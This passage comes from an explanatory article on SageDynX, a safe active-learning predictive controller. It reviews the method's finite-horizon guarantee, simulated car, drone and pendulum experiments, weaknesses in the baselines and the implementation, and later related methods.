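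The horizon also matters because the guarantee covers only the reward over $H$ steps, and the policies it compares must end those steps in the safe set. If that set contains only slow states, the best policy in the comparison must slow down by the end of each plan. A policy that is near-optimal in this sense could be far from optimal over a whole lap. Prajapat and colleagues leave infinite-horizon performance open.

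### Experiments with a car, a drone and a pendulum

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in three simulations, all with 31-step plans. A car had to follow a given path round a track, and a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path in a vertical plane, in a constant wind. A pendulum had to move from hanging at rest towards a target close to a wall, with a limit on its speed.

| | Pendulum | Car | Drone |
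|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Actions | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Measurements before the run | 27 | 64 | 256 |
| Sampled dynamics per plan | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Length of a time step | 0.015 s | 0.06 s | 0.1 s |
| Steps between model updates | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The experiments compared SageDynX with a controller that used only the initial data. The car and drone experiments also included a two-stage learner that explored first and then pursued the task. It explored for 1,000 steps (60 seconds) with the car and 500 steps (50 seconds) with the drone. Regret was the distance, summed over time, between the learner's position and that of a "clairvoyant" controller that knew the true dynamics.

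In both the car and drone tasks, SageDynX's regret, averaged over ten runs, was an order of magnitude lower than that of either alternative. SageDynX strayed from the clairvoyant path at first and then followed it closely. Prajapat and colleagues describe this convergence as rapid, but they show it only in plots and don't state how long it took. On the pendulum, the controller without learning avoided high speeds because its model was uncertain, and it stayed far from the best path, while SageDynX gradually approached it.

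The size of the advantage depends partly on the baselines. One is a two-stage learner, which builds up regret for as long as the experimenter makes it explore, so it might have done better with a shorter first stage. The other never updates its model. Neither is an ordinary passive learner, which might have done well because following a path already produces data near that path. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the gain came from active exploration.

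Prajapat and colleagues observed no constraint violations with the car or the drone. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per run. The paper gives no violation counts for the other controllers. The car's controller took $32.0 \pm 7.7$ milliseconds to compute a plan on a laptop processor and graphics card, about half the time available per step.

The implementation departs from the theory in several ways. It checks safety on 15 or 50 sampled dynamics but omits the extra margins needed for these samples to prove safety. The number of samples was instead adjusted until it gave a good approximation and the system stayed within its constraints. The planner chooses a fixed list of actions, although the theory allows feedback policies. The model is updated after a fixed number of steps, whereas the algorithm waits for a sufficiently informative measurement.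 For the car and the drone, a weighted sum of 9 or 21 chosen features replaces a full GP, which makes learning easier if the features suit the system.

The initial data for the pendulum and the drone came from a grid over the whole range of allowed states and actions. A real machine might not be able to collect such data safely before it has learned anything. The experiments therefore support the idea of exploring only as much as the task requires, but they don't test the guarantees.

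### Work since SageDynX

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies a similar stopping test to a different model, a recurrent neural network in which only the output layer's parameters change during learning. The controller solves a pessimistic problem to stay safe and an optimistic one to determine when to stop exploring. It stops when the two costs differ by no more than a tolerance proportional to the planning horizon. The method guarantees that the system always respects its constraints, that each exploration phase ends after finitely many iterations, and that the resulting controller performs almost as well as an MPC controller that has the true system model.

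*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* instead requires the engineer to start with only a stabilisable linear approximation of the process. The method learns the rest with a GP during operation. Its guarantees cover stability and constraint satisfaction.
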